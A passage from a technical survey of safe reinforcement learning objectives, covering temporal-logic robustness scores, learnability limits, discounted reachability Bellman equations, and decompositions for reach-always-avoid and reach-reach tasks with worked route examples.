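(In the rule for "and", Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, print a maximum. This must be a slip, since one true statement would then be enough.)

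For reach-always-avoid, the rules give

score = min(max r, min q)

where the inner maximum and minimum run over all steps. This is the score from earlier sections, which is 1 for C and −1 for A, B and D. Under the "until" formula for reach-avoid, B scores 2, C scores 1, and the other two score −1. For reach-reach, the score is the smaller of the best margins for the two targets.

The size of the score also measures robustness. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) explain in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a run with a score of ε still satisfies the formula after any disturbance that shifts the run by less than ε. If C's margins are distances in metres, a gust that moves the aircraft by half a metre can't make the run fail.

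So the objective is right for these tasks, at least when nothing is random, but it is hard to optimise step by step. Aksaray and colleagues give two reasons why Q-learning doesn't apply directly. The agent gets no immediate reward, because the score is defined only for a complete run, and the best action depends on the past and on the time left. For example, an agent that must visit a region within 100 steps can move away from it at step 5 and still reach it in time, but not at step 99.

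For reach-always-avoid without a deadline, Nägele and colleagues' method solves both problems by remembering two margins. More complex formulas need more memory. In an example from Aksaray and colleagues, an agent must visit regions A and B at least once in every three-minute window of a ten-minute mission. Remembering the best margins so far doesn't help, because the agent needs to know how long ago it visited each region.

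They redefine the state as a history of the most recent states, going back as far as the inner part of the formula requires, and replace the objective with an approximation that gives a reward at every step. With 100 positions and a window of ten steps, there are up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ such histories. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) replaces the histories with a few flags that record progress on parts of the formula. According to *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), both methods work only for formulas with up to two layers of temporal operators.

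Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai aim to cover all of STL with a reward machine that has a clock. In the patrol example, each moment creates a new obligation to visit A within the next three minutes. The automaton can be in several states at once, one for each open obligation, and records how long each has been open. The agent's memory is this list of states and times, which is shorter than a full history but can still grow. Bozkurt et al. show that any policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

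They also maximise the probability of success under small random errors in the measured margins, rather than the expected robustness score. An agent could earn a high expected score from a few excellent runs while often violating the formula. Under their objective, a wide margin makes success in one run more certain, but it can't compensate for a failure in another.

### Rewards that come too late

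Whatever memory it has, an agent rewarded only for satisfying the formula may explore for a long time without receiving any reward. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the formula leaving the timing open. For example, a formula for reaching regions A and B within 160 steps doesn't specify when to reach either, so it doesn't indicate which to approach first.

Their method, TGPO, picks the times before the run starts, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120. This turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals, so the agent can receive a reward at every step for its closeness to the current one. A second component uses the trained value estimates to search for timetables that are likely to succeed. Meng and colleagues report that TGPO improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best competing method across five simulated environments, which ranged from simple movement in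 a plane to a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state.

The drawback is that the training reward is again a weighted sum, combining closeness to the current goal, a bonus for each completed goal, a bonus for completing the task and a penalty for entering a forbidden region. If the penalty is too small, the agent may enter the forbidden region to reach its goals on time. The robustness score at the end of the run only partly counteracts this, because it is also one reward among several.

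### What finite data can't guarantee

Some formulas are not learnable even with unlimited memory and patience. The standard requires a learning algorithm to be probably approximately correct (PAC). For any ε and δ, it must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must do this in every environment, because the agent doesn't know its environment in advance.

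Yang and colleagues (2021) show why "eventually" fails this test. An agent starts in state g with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The best policy in either environment repeats the right action and reaches the goal with certainty. But until the agent first leaves g, it can't tell the two environments apart and can only guess which action is right.

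In N attempts, the agent leaves g with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 attempts, this is 63% for p = 0.001 but only 0.1% for p = 0.000001. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 2,302 samples when p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. The same example also proves this for the objective "never enter the dead end".

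Their theorem extends this to every LTL formula whose truth can't be settled within a fixed number of steps, including the formulas for reach-avoid, reach-always-avoid and reach-reach. Robustness scores don't help, because if the margin is 1 in the goal and −1 elsewhere, the score of "eventually reach the goal" only indicates whether the formula is true.

A discounted sum avoids the problem because the choice barely affects the score. With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, even the best policy is worth only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess can lose no more than that. Yang and colleagues (2023) generalise this by showing that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is some number of steps H after which later events cannot change the score by more than ε. For a discounted sum with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is 688. For "eventually", no H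 is large enough, because the first visit to the goal can always come later.

Reward machines with discounting meet this condition, and so does the scheme with γ₁ and γ₂ when both are fixed below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it guarantees only that some finite number of samples is enough. That number may be impractically large. The general proof treats each history of H steps as a separate state, and with ten states, four actions and H = 688, there are about 10¹¹⁰² histories.

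These results are compatible because they concern different objectives. The guarantee applies to the discounted scheme, under which an agent can prefer a late crash to a late arrival. Moving the discount factors closer to 1 corrects this preference but also increases H.

The negative result is a limited obstacle for the designer of a safe controller, because it does not apply when the objective has a deadline or when a lower limit on the transition probabilities is known. With a deadline, such as "reach the target within 1,000 steps and avoid the hazard for 1,000 steps", the outcome is known after 1,000 steps. The difficulty with p also does not arise in a deterministic system with finitely many states, where trying an action once in a state reveals its result. Rare events are still a problem. If an action leads to a crash once in a million steps, an agent that has tried it a thousand times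 will probably have no evidence of the danger.

### Solving one subgoal at a time

Guo and colleagues tested how well agents follow LTL formulas they haven't seen in training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, uses the automaton to split a formula into subgoals, each with something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The agent learns to solve such subgoals in general, then works through the automaton one subgoal at a time. The method treats avoidance as a constraint separate from the reward, and the agent learns a value for the worst future violation. The next section explains values of this type.

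In one experiment, a simulated robot with a lidar sensor had to keep achieving its goals among coloured zones and never enter a forbidden zone. The test episodes were ten times as long as the training episodes. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot entered the forbidden zone, averaged over five training runs with 100 test runs each.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
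| 1 | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% | 40% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 14% |

The two other methods received the same formulas but didn't treat safety separately. GenZ-LTL's robots also completed about twice as many rounds of their goals on the first two tasks, so caution alone doesn't explain their better safety. Part of the advantage may come from simplified observations, which reduce all the coloured zones to "reach" and "avoid". Even so, a correct formula doesn't produce a safe agent by itself. For example, if the reward is 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 for doing nothing, an agent attempts any task that it expects to complete more than half of the time.

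Working on one subgoal at a time can fail when actions taken for one subgoal affect later ones. Jackermeier and colleagues built a version of the same environment in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49%, 65% and 51% of runs. Their own method, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals and succeeded in 94%, 94% and 92%. StructLTL also replaces long lists of acceptable situations with short logical formulas, which helps when many statements can be true at once.

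The failures have the same cause as those of the reach-avoid agents in the first section. An agent that first solves "reach the target safely" and then "stay safe" has no reason to arrive in a state where the second subgoal is still possible. For reach-always-avoid and reach-reach, temporal logic states the task exactly and provides a memory of only three or four states. It is the most natural choice so far when a task has many stages in a particular order. It does not specify how to train the agent to take later stages into account from the start, a problem that the Bellman decompositions in a later section address.

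## Reachability values: one target and one hazard

In temporal logic, reach-avoid means staying out of the hazard until the agent is in the target. This task has its own Bellman equation, which an agent can solve without an automaton, a flag or any other record of the past. The equation comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the starting states from which a controller can accomplish a task. In continuous time, engineers find these states by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, usually on a grid of states. In discrete time, that equation becomes a variant of the Bellman equation, so an agent can learn the solution from experience.

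### What the sign of the value means

Each task gives a complete run a score, based on the target margin r, the safety margin q or both.

| Task | Score of a run |
|---|---|
| Reach | The highest r |
| Avoid | The lowest q |
| Reach-avoid | The highest value, over all steps t, of the smaller of r at step t and the lowest q up to step t |

The value of a state is the best score any policy can achieve from there. The highest r is positive exactly when the run enters the target, and the lowest q is positive exactly when the run never enters the hazard. The reach-avoid score is positive exactly when, at some step, the agent is in the target and has not yet been in the hazard. In a finite deterministic system, the value is therefore positive exactly when some policy accomplishes the task.

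This works without weights or penalties. If the designer measures r in feet instead of metres, the values change but keep their signs. The change can still affect which successful route the agent prefers.

### Deriving the Bellman equations

The lowest safety margin of a run is either the current one or the lowest one still to come, whichever is smaller. The agent can influence only the second, so the avoid value satisfies

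V(s) = min{ q(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The reach value satisfies the same equation with r in place of q and a maximum in place of the minimum.

For reach-avoid, the run can either count the current state as its arrival, which scores min{r(s), q(s)}, or continue. If it continues, its score is the smaller of q(s) and the value of the next state, because a hazard now spoils any later arrival. The value is the larger of these two scores, which simplifies to

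V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner maximum is the larger of the value of arriving now and the value of arriving later. The outer minimum makes the value negative in the hazard, no matter what the agent could reach from there.

On route B, the last state has a value of min(−1, −1) = −1. The state before it is safe but outside the target, so its value is min{2, max{−1, −1}} = −1. The second state is in the target, and its value is min{2, max{2, −1}} = 2. The first state's value is min{2, max{−1, 2}} = 2. The same calculation gives −1 for A, 1 for C and −1 for D.

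One number per state is enough here because the past can't reverse the ranking of two futures, though it can make them tie. A low safety margin in the past puts the same upper limit on every future's score, and an earlier safe arrival puts the same lower limit on it.

### Why the equations need a discount

Like Cui and Yu's undiscounted minimum, these updates aren't contractions, so a wrong initial guess can last forever in a system with loops. Suppose an agent can only move back and forth between two safe states with q = 3 and r = −1. It can never reach the target, so the correct value is −1. But the update returns min{3, max{−1, V}}, which equals V for any V between −1 and 3. If the initial guess is 2 for both states, it stays at 2, and the positive sign wrongly indicates that the agent can reach the target.

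Cui and Yu's remedy is to multiply the future value by γ, but then every policy that stays safe forever has an avoid value of 0. Fisac and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, discount differently. In the form in which Hsu and colleagues restate it, their update for the avoid value is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · q(s) + γ · min{ q(s), max over a of V(s′) }

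Here 1 − γ is again the probability that the process ends. If it ends, the score is just the current margin. An agent that keeps a margin of 3 forever now has a value of 3.

Hsu and colleagues extend this idea to reach-avoid. If the process ends now, the score is the smaller of the two current margins, so

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{r(s), q(s)} + γ · min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

This update is a contraction for the same reason as Cui and Yu's: minima and maxima never widen the gap between two sets of estimates, and γ shrinks it. The new first term doesn't depend on the estimates. Q-learning with this update therefore converges in a finite deterministic system, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. (The printed Q-learning rule takes a maximum over the next actions, where the paper's minimising controller needs a minimum.)

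For the circling agent, each update now multiplies the distance from the correct value by γ. Starting from a guess of 2, the estimate becomes negative after 11 updates with γ = 0.9, but only after about 11,000 with γ = 0.9999.

### How discounting moves the boundary

As a side effect, the correction can give discounted values the wrong sign, making a state look safe when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose an agent has a safety margin of 3 now but will crash in n steps whatever it does, with a margin of −1. Its discounted avoid value is 3 − 4γⁿ. This is positive if the crash is at least 3 steps away with γ = 0.9, 29 steps with γ = 0.99, or 2,877 steps with γ = 0.9999.

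In reach-avoid, the error goes the other way. If the process ends early in an avoid task, the agent has succeeded, because nothing bad has happened yet. If it ends early in a reach-avoid task, the agent has usually failed, because it hasn't arrived. Discounting therefore lowers reach-avoid values, as the routes show:

| Route | No discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
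| B | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.7, C looks like a failure although it reaches the target safely. If r is −1 outside the target and 1 inside it, and the safety margins are wide enough, a state n steps from the target has a value of 2γⁿ − 1. This value is positive for n up to 13 when γ = 0.95, 68 when γ = 0.99 and 6,931 when γ = 0.9999.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states whose discounted value indicates success never includes a state from which the task is impossible. The set grows as γ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the correct set as γ approaches 1. The agent may therefore refuse a feasible task, but for a safe controller this is a better error than accepting an impossible one.

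The choice of γ also affects training. Hsu and colleagues found that convergence was extremely slow when they started with γ = 0.99, and that their neural network couldn't learn the values well. In some experiments, they therefore started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every twentieth of the training, up to a limit of γ = 0.999999.

### Discounting that keeps the sign

Two recent papers discount the margins themselves, which keeps the boundary in place. A reward of r after t seconds counts as e^(−λt) · r, where λ is a positive discount rate. Since the factor is always positive, it can't turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

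El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) apply this to the reach value in continuous time in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. Their update looks ahead by a short interval σ and compares two quantities: the best discounted target margin within the interval, and e^(−λσ) times the value of the state at the end of the interval. It takes the larger of the two, maximized over controls. They prove that the update is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ) and that its only solution also solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so the sign stays correct for any discount rate.

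In discrete time, with a one-step look-ahead, this is essentially Cui and Yu's update for the maximum. The new part is the exact link to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. El-Hajj and colleagues say that earlier work had either a contraction or the correct boundary, but not both in one Bellman equation. That seems too strong, because Li, Gong and Herbert prove both properties for the harder reach-avoid problem, including when an opponent controls the disturbances, in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2026), which El-Hajj and colleagues don't cite.

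El-Hajj and colleagues tested their update on two small systems with a known model. In the first, a mass on a line, with position and velocity as its state, had to reach a target. In the second, a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, had to avoid a circular region. For each sampled state, they simulated every control in a finite list and trained a neural network on the results. They acknowledge that this is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to learning in an unknown environment.

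The learned values closely matched a numerical reference solution on both systems. Only the car experiment tested the location of the boundary, because the mass can reach its target from every state given unlimited time. The car's learned boundary lined up well with the undiscounted one. Future work includes extending the method to reach-avoid problems, disturbances and random outcomes, and proving that training with a neural network converges.

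The car was also an easy case in that its unavoidable crashes happen soon. As with Cui and Yu's discounted minimum, the value of a state where a crash is unavoidable approaches 0 as the crash gets further away, and 0 is also the value of a state that is safe forever. At the discount rate in the experiments, the margin of a crash 10 seconds away is multiplied by only 0.00005. But at the listed speed and steering limits, a car that can no longer avoid the region enters it within about a second, so the margin is still multiplied by around 0.4.

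A boundary that is exact in theory may therefore be hard to use with a neural network. If the target margin is again −1 outside the target and 1 inside it, a state n steps from the target has a value of γⁿ under the new discounting and 2γⁿ − 1 under that of Hsu and colleagues. A state that can't reach the target has a value of 0 under the first and −1 under the second. The second set of values is the first doubled and shifted down by 1, so both make distant targets equally hard to tell apart from unreachable ones. But the new boundary lies where the values are hardest to distinguish, so a small error can make a failure look like a success, while the older boundary leaves a buffer against such errors.

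Li and colleagues computed their examples by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation numerically, so these don't settle how well the method works with learning.

### An early comparison with sums

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared their objective with a discounted sum of rewards on a simple problem. A point moves upwards at a constant speed and can steer left or right. It has to reach a target box without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving the area. For the discounted sum, they set a reward of 1 for reaching the target, a penalty for hitting an obstacle and zero elsewhere. They trained 50 agents with each objective.

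With a penalty of 0.1, agents trained on the sum learned much more slowly than those trained on the reach-avoid objective. With a penalty of 1, they did reasonably well, but their final success rate was lower and their paths often passed close to the obstacles. On a second map with two thin obstacles, agents trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the central region, even when hitting an obstacle ended the training episode.

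This is weak evidence about the objectives, because the agents also differed in other ways. The reach-avoid agents received signed distances to the target and the obstacles at every step, while the sum agents received a signal only on contact. The discount factors were 0.9999 for reach-avoid and 0.95 for the sum. A designer could also give the sum agents distance-based rewards, but Massiani and colleagues found that such rewards can raise the penalty needed for safety. The experiment does show that the reach-avoid agents learned well without anyone having to choose a penalty.

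### How reliable the learned values are

The guarantees above apply when the values are stored in a table. Hsu and colleagues also trained neural networks and checked whether the sign of the learned value matched the outcome of running the learned policy. A false success is a case where the sign corresponds to reaching the target safely but the policy fails.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
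|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, fast turning | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, slow turning | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two cars, attacker and defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In theory, discounting should prevent false successes altogether, so these errors come from the learning. They are also more frequent on the larger systems.

Hsu and colleagues address this by using the network only to choose actions and simulating the policy before relying on it. A state counts as successful only if the simulated run from it succeeds, so there are no false successes if the simulator is accurate. The same check can also protect an agent that is following another policy. Before each action, the agent simulates whether the reach-avoid policy could still succeed afterwards. If not, it follows the reach-avoid policy instead.

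This check is weaker against an opponent, because beating a learned opponent in simulation doesn't prove that the policy would beat the strongest one. In the game with two cars, the attacker has to reach a target before the defender catches it. The update assumes that the defender makes the most damaging reply to each of the attacker's actions, so a positive value should mean that the attacker succeeds whatever the defender does. To test this, Hsu and colleagues tried 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) sequences of defensive moves from each of a sample of states. In 33% of the states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender in simulation, at least one of these sequences stopped it.

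Larger systems are possible for at least some tasks. Ganai and colleagues list published results with 18 state variables for the safety values of Fisac and colleagues, and with 17 for a 2023 method by So and Fan that also makes the system settle in the target.

### Adding a cost to minimise

Often several policies reach the target safely, and the designer wants the one that uses the least fuel or energy. The reach-avoid value doesn't help with this choice, because maximising it selects the route with the widest margins. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) points out that any policy whose value indicates success accomplishes the task, so there is no need to maximise the value further. The paper's method, RC-PPO, instead minimises a total cost among the policies that succeed.

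It turns the problem into a plain reach problem by adding two numbers to the state: a flag that records whether the agent has ever been in the hazard, and the remaining budget z, which starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each action. The agent succeeds if it is in the target with the flag unset and z at least 0. The designer can express this as a single margin m, the smallest of the target margin, z, and a constant that is positive while the flag is unset and negative afterwards. The minimum cost is the lowest starting budget from which the agent can succeed.

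Suppose each step costs 5 on route B and 2 on route C. The agent reaches the target in two steps on B, at a total cost of 10, and in three steps on C, at a total cost of 6. With a budget of 8, it would arrive with −2 left on B and 2 left on C, so only C succeeds. The lowest budget that works is 6, on route C, so the agent takes C. If each step costs 1 on both routes, the total is 2 on B and 3 on C, so the agent takes B and still enters the hazard afterwards.

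Training has two phases. In the first, the agent starts each run with a random budget and learns one policy and one value function that cover the whole range of budgets. PPO needs a policy that picks actions at random, so the reach equation has to include an average:

V(s) = E[ max{ m(s), V(s′) } ]

So and colleagues call this the stochastic reachability equation. It approximates the expected highest margin of a run, but it can be too low for the same reason as Cui and Yu's maximum update. Its sign also no longer reliably indicates whether a run will succeed. If the next action leads with equal probability to a final margin of 2 or −1, the value is 0.5, even though half of the runs fail.

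The second phase removes this problem by having the agent always take its most likely action. The value function is then trained further on this deterministic policy. Since the method also assumes a deterministic system, the equation no longer contains an average and is again exact, apart from discounting. The agent then uses bisection to search for the lowest budget with a successful value.

Discounting can still distort this search, because RC-PPO uses the same (1 − γ) term as Hsu and colleagues. As So and colleagues prove, the sign stays correct if the margins of successful runs are large enough compared with those of unsuccessful runs, so they set the target margin to 300 everywhere in the target. But m is also limited by the remaining budget, which can be close to 0 even in a successful run, so the search may settle on a slightly higher budget than necessary.

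### How much RC-PPO saves

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, flying a quadrotor through wind and controlling a fixed-wing aircraft. The other methods rarely reached the target when they received a reward only on arrival. With extra rewards for getting closer, some reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's total cost was up to 57% lower than theirs. On the pendulum, RC-PPO saved energy by swinging back and forth for longer. In the wind task, it flew with the wind at first and reached the target sooner.

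The comparison may be unfair to some of the constrained methods, because So and colleagues set those methods' cost limits at one tenth, one third or all of RC-PPO's own average cost. If RC-PPO is close to optimal, it may be impossible to reach the target within the two lower limits. A separate search over dozens of reward weights for ordinary PPO is more convincing, since RC-PPO did better than every trade-off between success and cost that the search found.

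So and colleagues also give an example in which no weighting of reward and cost produces the lowest-cost successful policy. From the first of two starting states, the agent can reach a goal with reward 10 at a cost of 10, or one with reward 20 at a cost of 20. From the second, it can reach a goal with reward 20 at a cost of 30, or give up at no cost. The agent picks the lower-cost goal from the first state only if the weight on cost is above 1, but it chooses to reach the goal from the second state only if the weight is below ⅔.

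However, this difficulty comes from giving the goals different rewards. With a reward of 40 for every goal and a weight of 1, the agent earns 30 or 20 in the first state and 10 or 0 in the second, so it chooses correctly in both. In an undiscounted deterministic problem, giving every arrival the same reward always works if that reward is large enough and the hazard is ruled out. RC-PPO's advantage is that it does not require knowing how large the reward must be.

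Random disturbances reduce RC-PPO's cost advantage. When So and colleagues added noise to the actions in the pendulum task, RC-PPO still reached the goal every time. Without noise, its additional cost was 35.3, compared with 92.0 for the next best method that reliably reached the goal. With the largest noise, the costs were 132.9 and 150.2, respectively. So and colleagues also note that the theory assumes a deterministic system, which rules out training on randomly varied simulations, a common way to prepare robots for the real world.

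### When success is impossible, and after arrival

If no policy can accomplish the task, maximizing the reach-avoid value can lead the agent into the hazard even when it could stay safe. Suppose the agent can either reach the target by crossing the edge of the hazard, with q = −0.1, or stay safe at a distance from the target, with r = −1. The first option has a value of −0.1 and the second has a value of −1, so the agent chooses the first and enters the hazard. RC-PPO has a similar weakness, since two failing policies can have the same value when only one of them is unsafe. A designer can avoid this by switching to the avoid value whenever the reach-avoid value isn't positive.

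A more basic limitation is that the value ignores everything after arrival. Among the four routes, the agent therefore picks B, which ends in the hazard. Any state in the target and outside the hazard has a positive value, even if a crash is unavoidable one step later. Simulating the policy doesn't reveal the crash if the simulation stops at the target.

For one target and one hazard, the reach-avoid value is exact up to the moment of arrival. It keeps the two margins separate and needs no memory, and its sign shows whether the task is possible. That makes it the right objective when arrival ends the task, as in spacecraft docking. It can also handle disturbances if the designer treats them as an opponent's moves, but it doesn't give a probability of success when outcomes are random.

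Li and colleagues define a stricter task, called stabilize-avoid, that also covers what happens after the system reaches the target. The system must reach the target, stay out of the hazard forever, and settle into a region inside the target where the controller can hold it despite the worst disturbance. Their method combines the reach-avoid value with a second function, which measures the largest deviation from that region over the whole future. This function weights later deviations exponentially more, so it is finite only if the system approaches the region exponentially fast. They demonstrated the method on a Dubins car with three state variables.

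If each route stays in its last state, C satisfies this stricter task and B doesn't. But a fixed-wing aircraft that has to pass through a small stretch of airspace can't stay there, so its mission is impossible under stabilize-avoid, while reach-avoid allows a plan that crashes after reaching the target. Such a mission needs the reach-always-avoid value, which the next section derives.

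## Two objectives at once: splitting the problem into reachability problems

Maximizing the reach-avoid value selects route B because the value doesn't depend on what happens after the agent reaches the target. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Sharpless and colleagues correct this by changing the target margin while keeping the same equation. Reaching the target is now worth no more than the agent's ability to stay safe afterwards, and the problem is otherwise an ordinary reach-avoid problem. A similar change handles tasks with two targets.

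### The two values

The score of a run depends on its best and worst moments:

reach-always-avoid score = min{ highest r, lowest q }

reach-reach score = min{ highest r₁, highest r₂ }

Here r₁ and r₂ are the margins of two targets, and the highest and lowest values are taken over the whole run. V_RAA(s) and V_RR(s) are the best scores that any sequence of actions can achieve from state s. As with the other reachability values, each sign shows whether the corresponding task is possible from s.

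The scores are the robustness scores of the corresponding temporal-logic formulas, so they aren't new. The difficulty is finding the best achievable score step by step.

Solving the two parts separately and taking the smaller score doesn't work, because the two best scores can come from different routes. With route C removed from the test problem, the best reach score is 3 (route A) and the best avoid score is also 3 (route D), but the best reach-always-avoid score is −1.

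### Reach-always-avoid as a reach-avoid problem

Suppose the agent counts step t of a run as its arrival. The score for this arrival is the smallest of three numbers: the target margin at step t, the lowest safety margin up to step t, and the lowest safety margin from step t onwards. Once the agent has arrived, the target no longer matters, so it should make the third number as high as possible. The highest it can achieve is V_A, the avoid value of the state at step t. The arrival is therefore worth

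min{ r(s_t), V_A(s_t), lowest q up to step t }

This is the reach-avoid score from the previous section, except that a modified margin takes the place of r:

r̃(s) = min{ r(s), V_A(s) }

Sharpless and colleagues prove that V_RAA equals the reach-avoid value for r̃ and q. It therefore satisfies the equation of Hsu and colleagues with one term changed:

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r̃(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

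The agent first solves the avoid problem, ignoring the target, and then solves the reach-avoid problem with the modified margin. The table shows this calculation for the four routes.

| Route | Target margin r | Avoid value V_A | Modified margin r̃ | V_RAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 3, 3, 3 | −1, 2, 2, 2 | −1, 2, 2, 2 | −1 |
| B | −1, 2, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| C | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 |
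| D | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

Route B is in the target at step 2, but a crash is already unavoidable, so its modified margin there is min(2, −1) = −1. Route C has a modified margin of 1 when it arrives at step 3, and it is the only route with a positive value. Route A has positive modified margins after its first step, but the hazard at that step limits its value to −1.

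The agent can leave the target as long as it has somewhere safe to go next, whereas in stabilize-avoid it has to stay. The aircraft from the previous section can therefore fly through its stretch of airspace and leave.

### Reach-reach as three reach problems

With two targets, the agent reaches one of them first. If that is target 1, the visit is worth no more than V_R2, the best margin the agent can still achieve in target 2. The same is true with the targets exchanged, so the modified margin is

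r̃(s) = max{ min{r₁(s), V_R2(s)}, min{r₂(s), V_R1(s)} }

Sharpless and colleagues prove that V_RR equals the reach value for this margin. The agent solves three reach problems, one for each target and one for r̃.

One of their examples is a boat that has to deliver supplies to two islands, one on the west side of a wide river and one on the east. From its starting point upstream, the boat can reach either island, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other. Let each island's margin be 1 at the island and −1 elsewhere. Both reach values are 1 at the start, even though the boat cannot reach both islands. At the west island, r₁ is 1 and V_R2 is −1, so the modified margin is max{min(1, −1), min(−1, 1)} = −1. It is also −1 at the east island and everywhere else, so V_RR is correctly −1. If the engine were strong enough for the boat to cross, V_R2 and the modified margin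 would both be 1 at the west island.

### What the agent has to remember

These values depend only on the current state because they describe runs that start there. An agent in the middle of a run may also need to know its past, like the agent in the first section that is between two targets and has to know which one it has already visited.

For reach-always-avoid, Sharpless and colleagues describe a robot that can either cross a cone, a minor hazard, to reach the target, or turn right and avoid the cone. Suppose the target margin is 2 in the target and −3 elsewhere, and the safety margin is −1 at the cone and 1 elsewhere. If the robot hasn't visited the target, crossing the cone scores min(2, −1) = −1 and turning right scores min(−3, 1) = −3, so it should cross. If it has already visited the target, crossing still scores −1 but turning right scores min(2, 1) = 1, so it should turn right.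 A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to do the same thing in both cases, so it can't be optimal in both.

They therefore add two numbers to the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the highest target margin so far, y, and the lowest safety margin so far, z. After each step, the agent replaces y with max{y, r} and z with min{z, q}. For reach-reach, the two numbers are the highest margin so far for each target. Sharpless and colleagues prove that a policy using this expanded state does as well as the best sequence of actions from any starting state, so more memory would not help.

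The proof also shows how to build the policy from the solved parts. For reach-always-avoid, the agent follows the reach-avoid policy for r̃ until its next step would lower the smallest of y, z and V_A. It then takes the avoid policy's action instead. For reach-reach, the agent follows the policy for r̃ until its best margin in one target is at least the value of the current state, then heads for the other target.

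A reach-reach agent can fail its task altogether without memory, but a reach-always-avoid agent depends on memory less. In the cone example, crossing the cone is a failure whether or not the robot has already visited the target, and memory only helps the robot avoid a needless failure after the visit. In a finite deterministic system, a reach-always-avoid agent can succeed without memory wherever success is possible. It only has to stay among the states from which it can remain safe forever and, when a path through them to the target exists, take the shortest one. After its first visit it may return to the target needlessly, but it stays safe, so memory affects only the size of its score.

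### A weak point of the discounted version

Both new equations have the same difficulty with loops as the older ones, so Sharpless and colleagues train with the discounted forms from the previous section, which approach the correct values as γ approaches 1.

For a fixed γ, however, the modified margin can have the wrong sign. Discounting lowers reach-avoid values, which makes the agent too cautious, but it raises avoid values when a crash is far away. The reach-always-avoid calculation uses an avoid value as an input, so the guarantee that discounting never makes an impossible task look possible no longer applies. Suppose route B kept its safety margin of 2 for n steps after reaching the target and then entered the hazard. The discounted avoid value at the target would be 2 − 3γⁿ. With γ = 0.999, the final setting for two of the four simulated systems in the experiments, this value would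 be positive and the visit would count as a success if the crash were at least 406 steps away.

### The claim about earlier objectives

Sharpless and colleagues justify their approach partly by the limits of earlier work. They say the general objectives of Wang et al., Cui and Yu, and Tang et al. either can't handle several rewards and penalties at once in safe control or aren't tailored to it, and that methods designed for several rewards still use discounted sums.

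They don't say which criticism applies to which paper. Wang et al.'s planner can handle the task but isn't tailored to it. Cui and Yu's update can't, in general, maximise the reach-always-avoid score without extra memory, and Tang et al.'s method doesn't always find the best policy.

The list omits Nägele and colleagues, whom the paper doesn't cite. Their method maximises exactly the same scores and keeps the same two numbers in memory, but the agent must learn values for every combination of those numbers. The decomposition needs only two or three tables of the original size, and the agent uses its memory only to decide which policy to follow.

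### DOHJ-PPO

For larger systems, Sharpless and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks and train them with a version of PPO called DOHJ-PPO. Each task or subtask has its own policy network and its own value network. For reach-always-avoid, the subtask is to avoid the hazard. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for the full task and record the margins.
2. Start runs of the avoid policy from states that the full-task policy visited.
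3. Estimate V_A along the full-task runs with the current avoid network, and calculate the modified margin.
4. Update both value networks, each with its own discounted equation.
5. Update both policies in the usual way for PPO.

Reach-reach works the same way with two subtasks, one for each target. The networks learn at the same time, so early in training the modified margins come from poor estimates of V_A.

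Without step 2, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard methods. An avoid policy that trains alone may learn to stay safe in a part of the environment far from the target, and its value estimates near the target are then unreliable.

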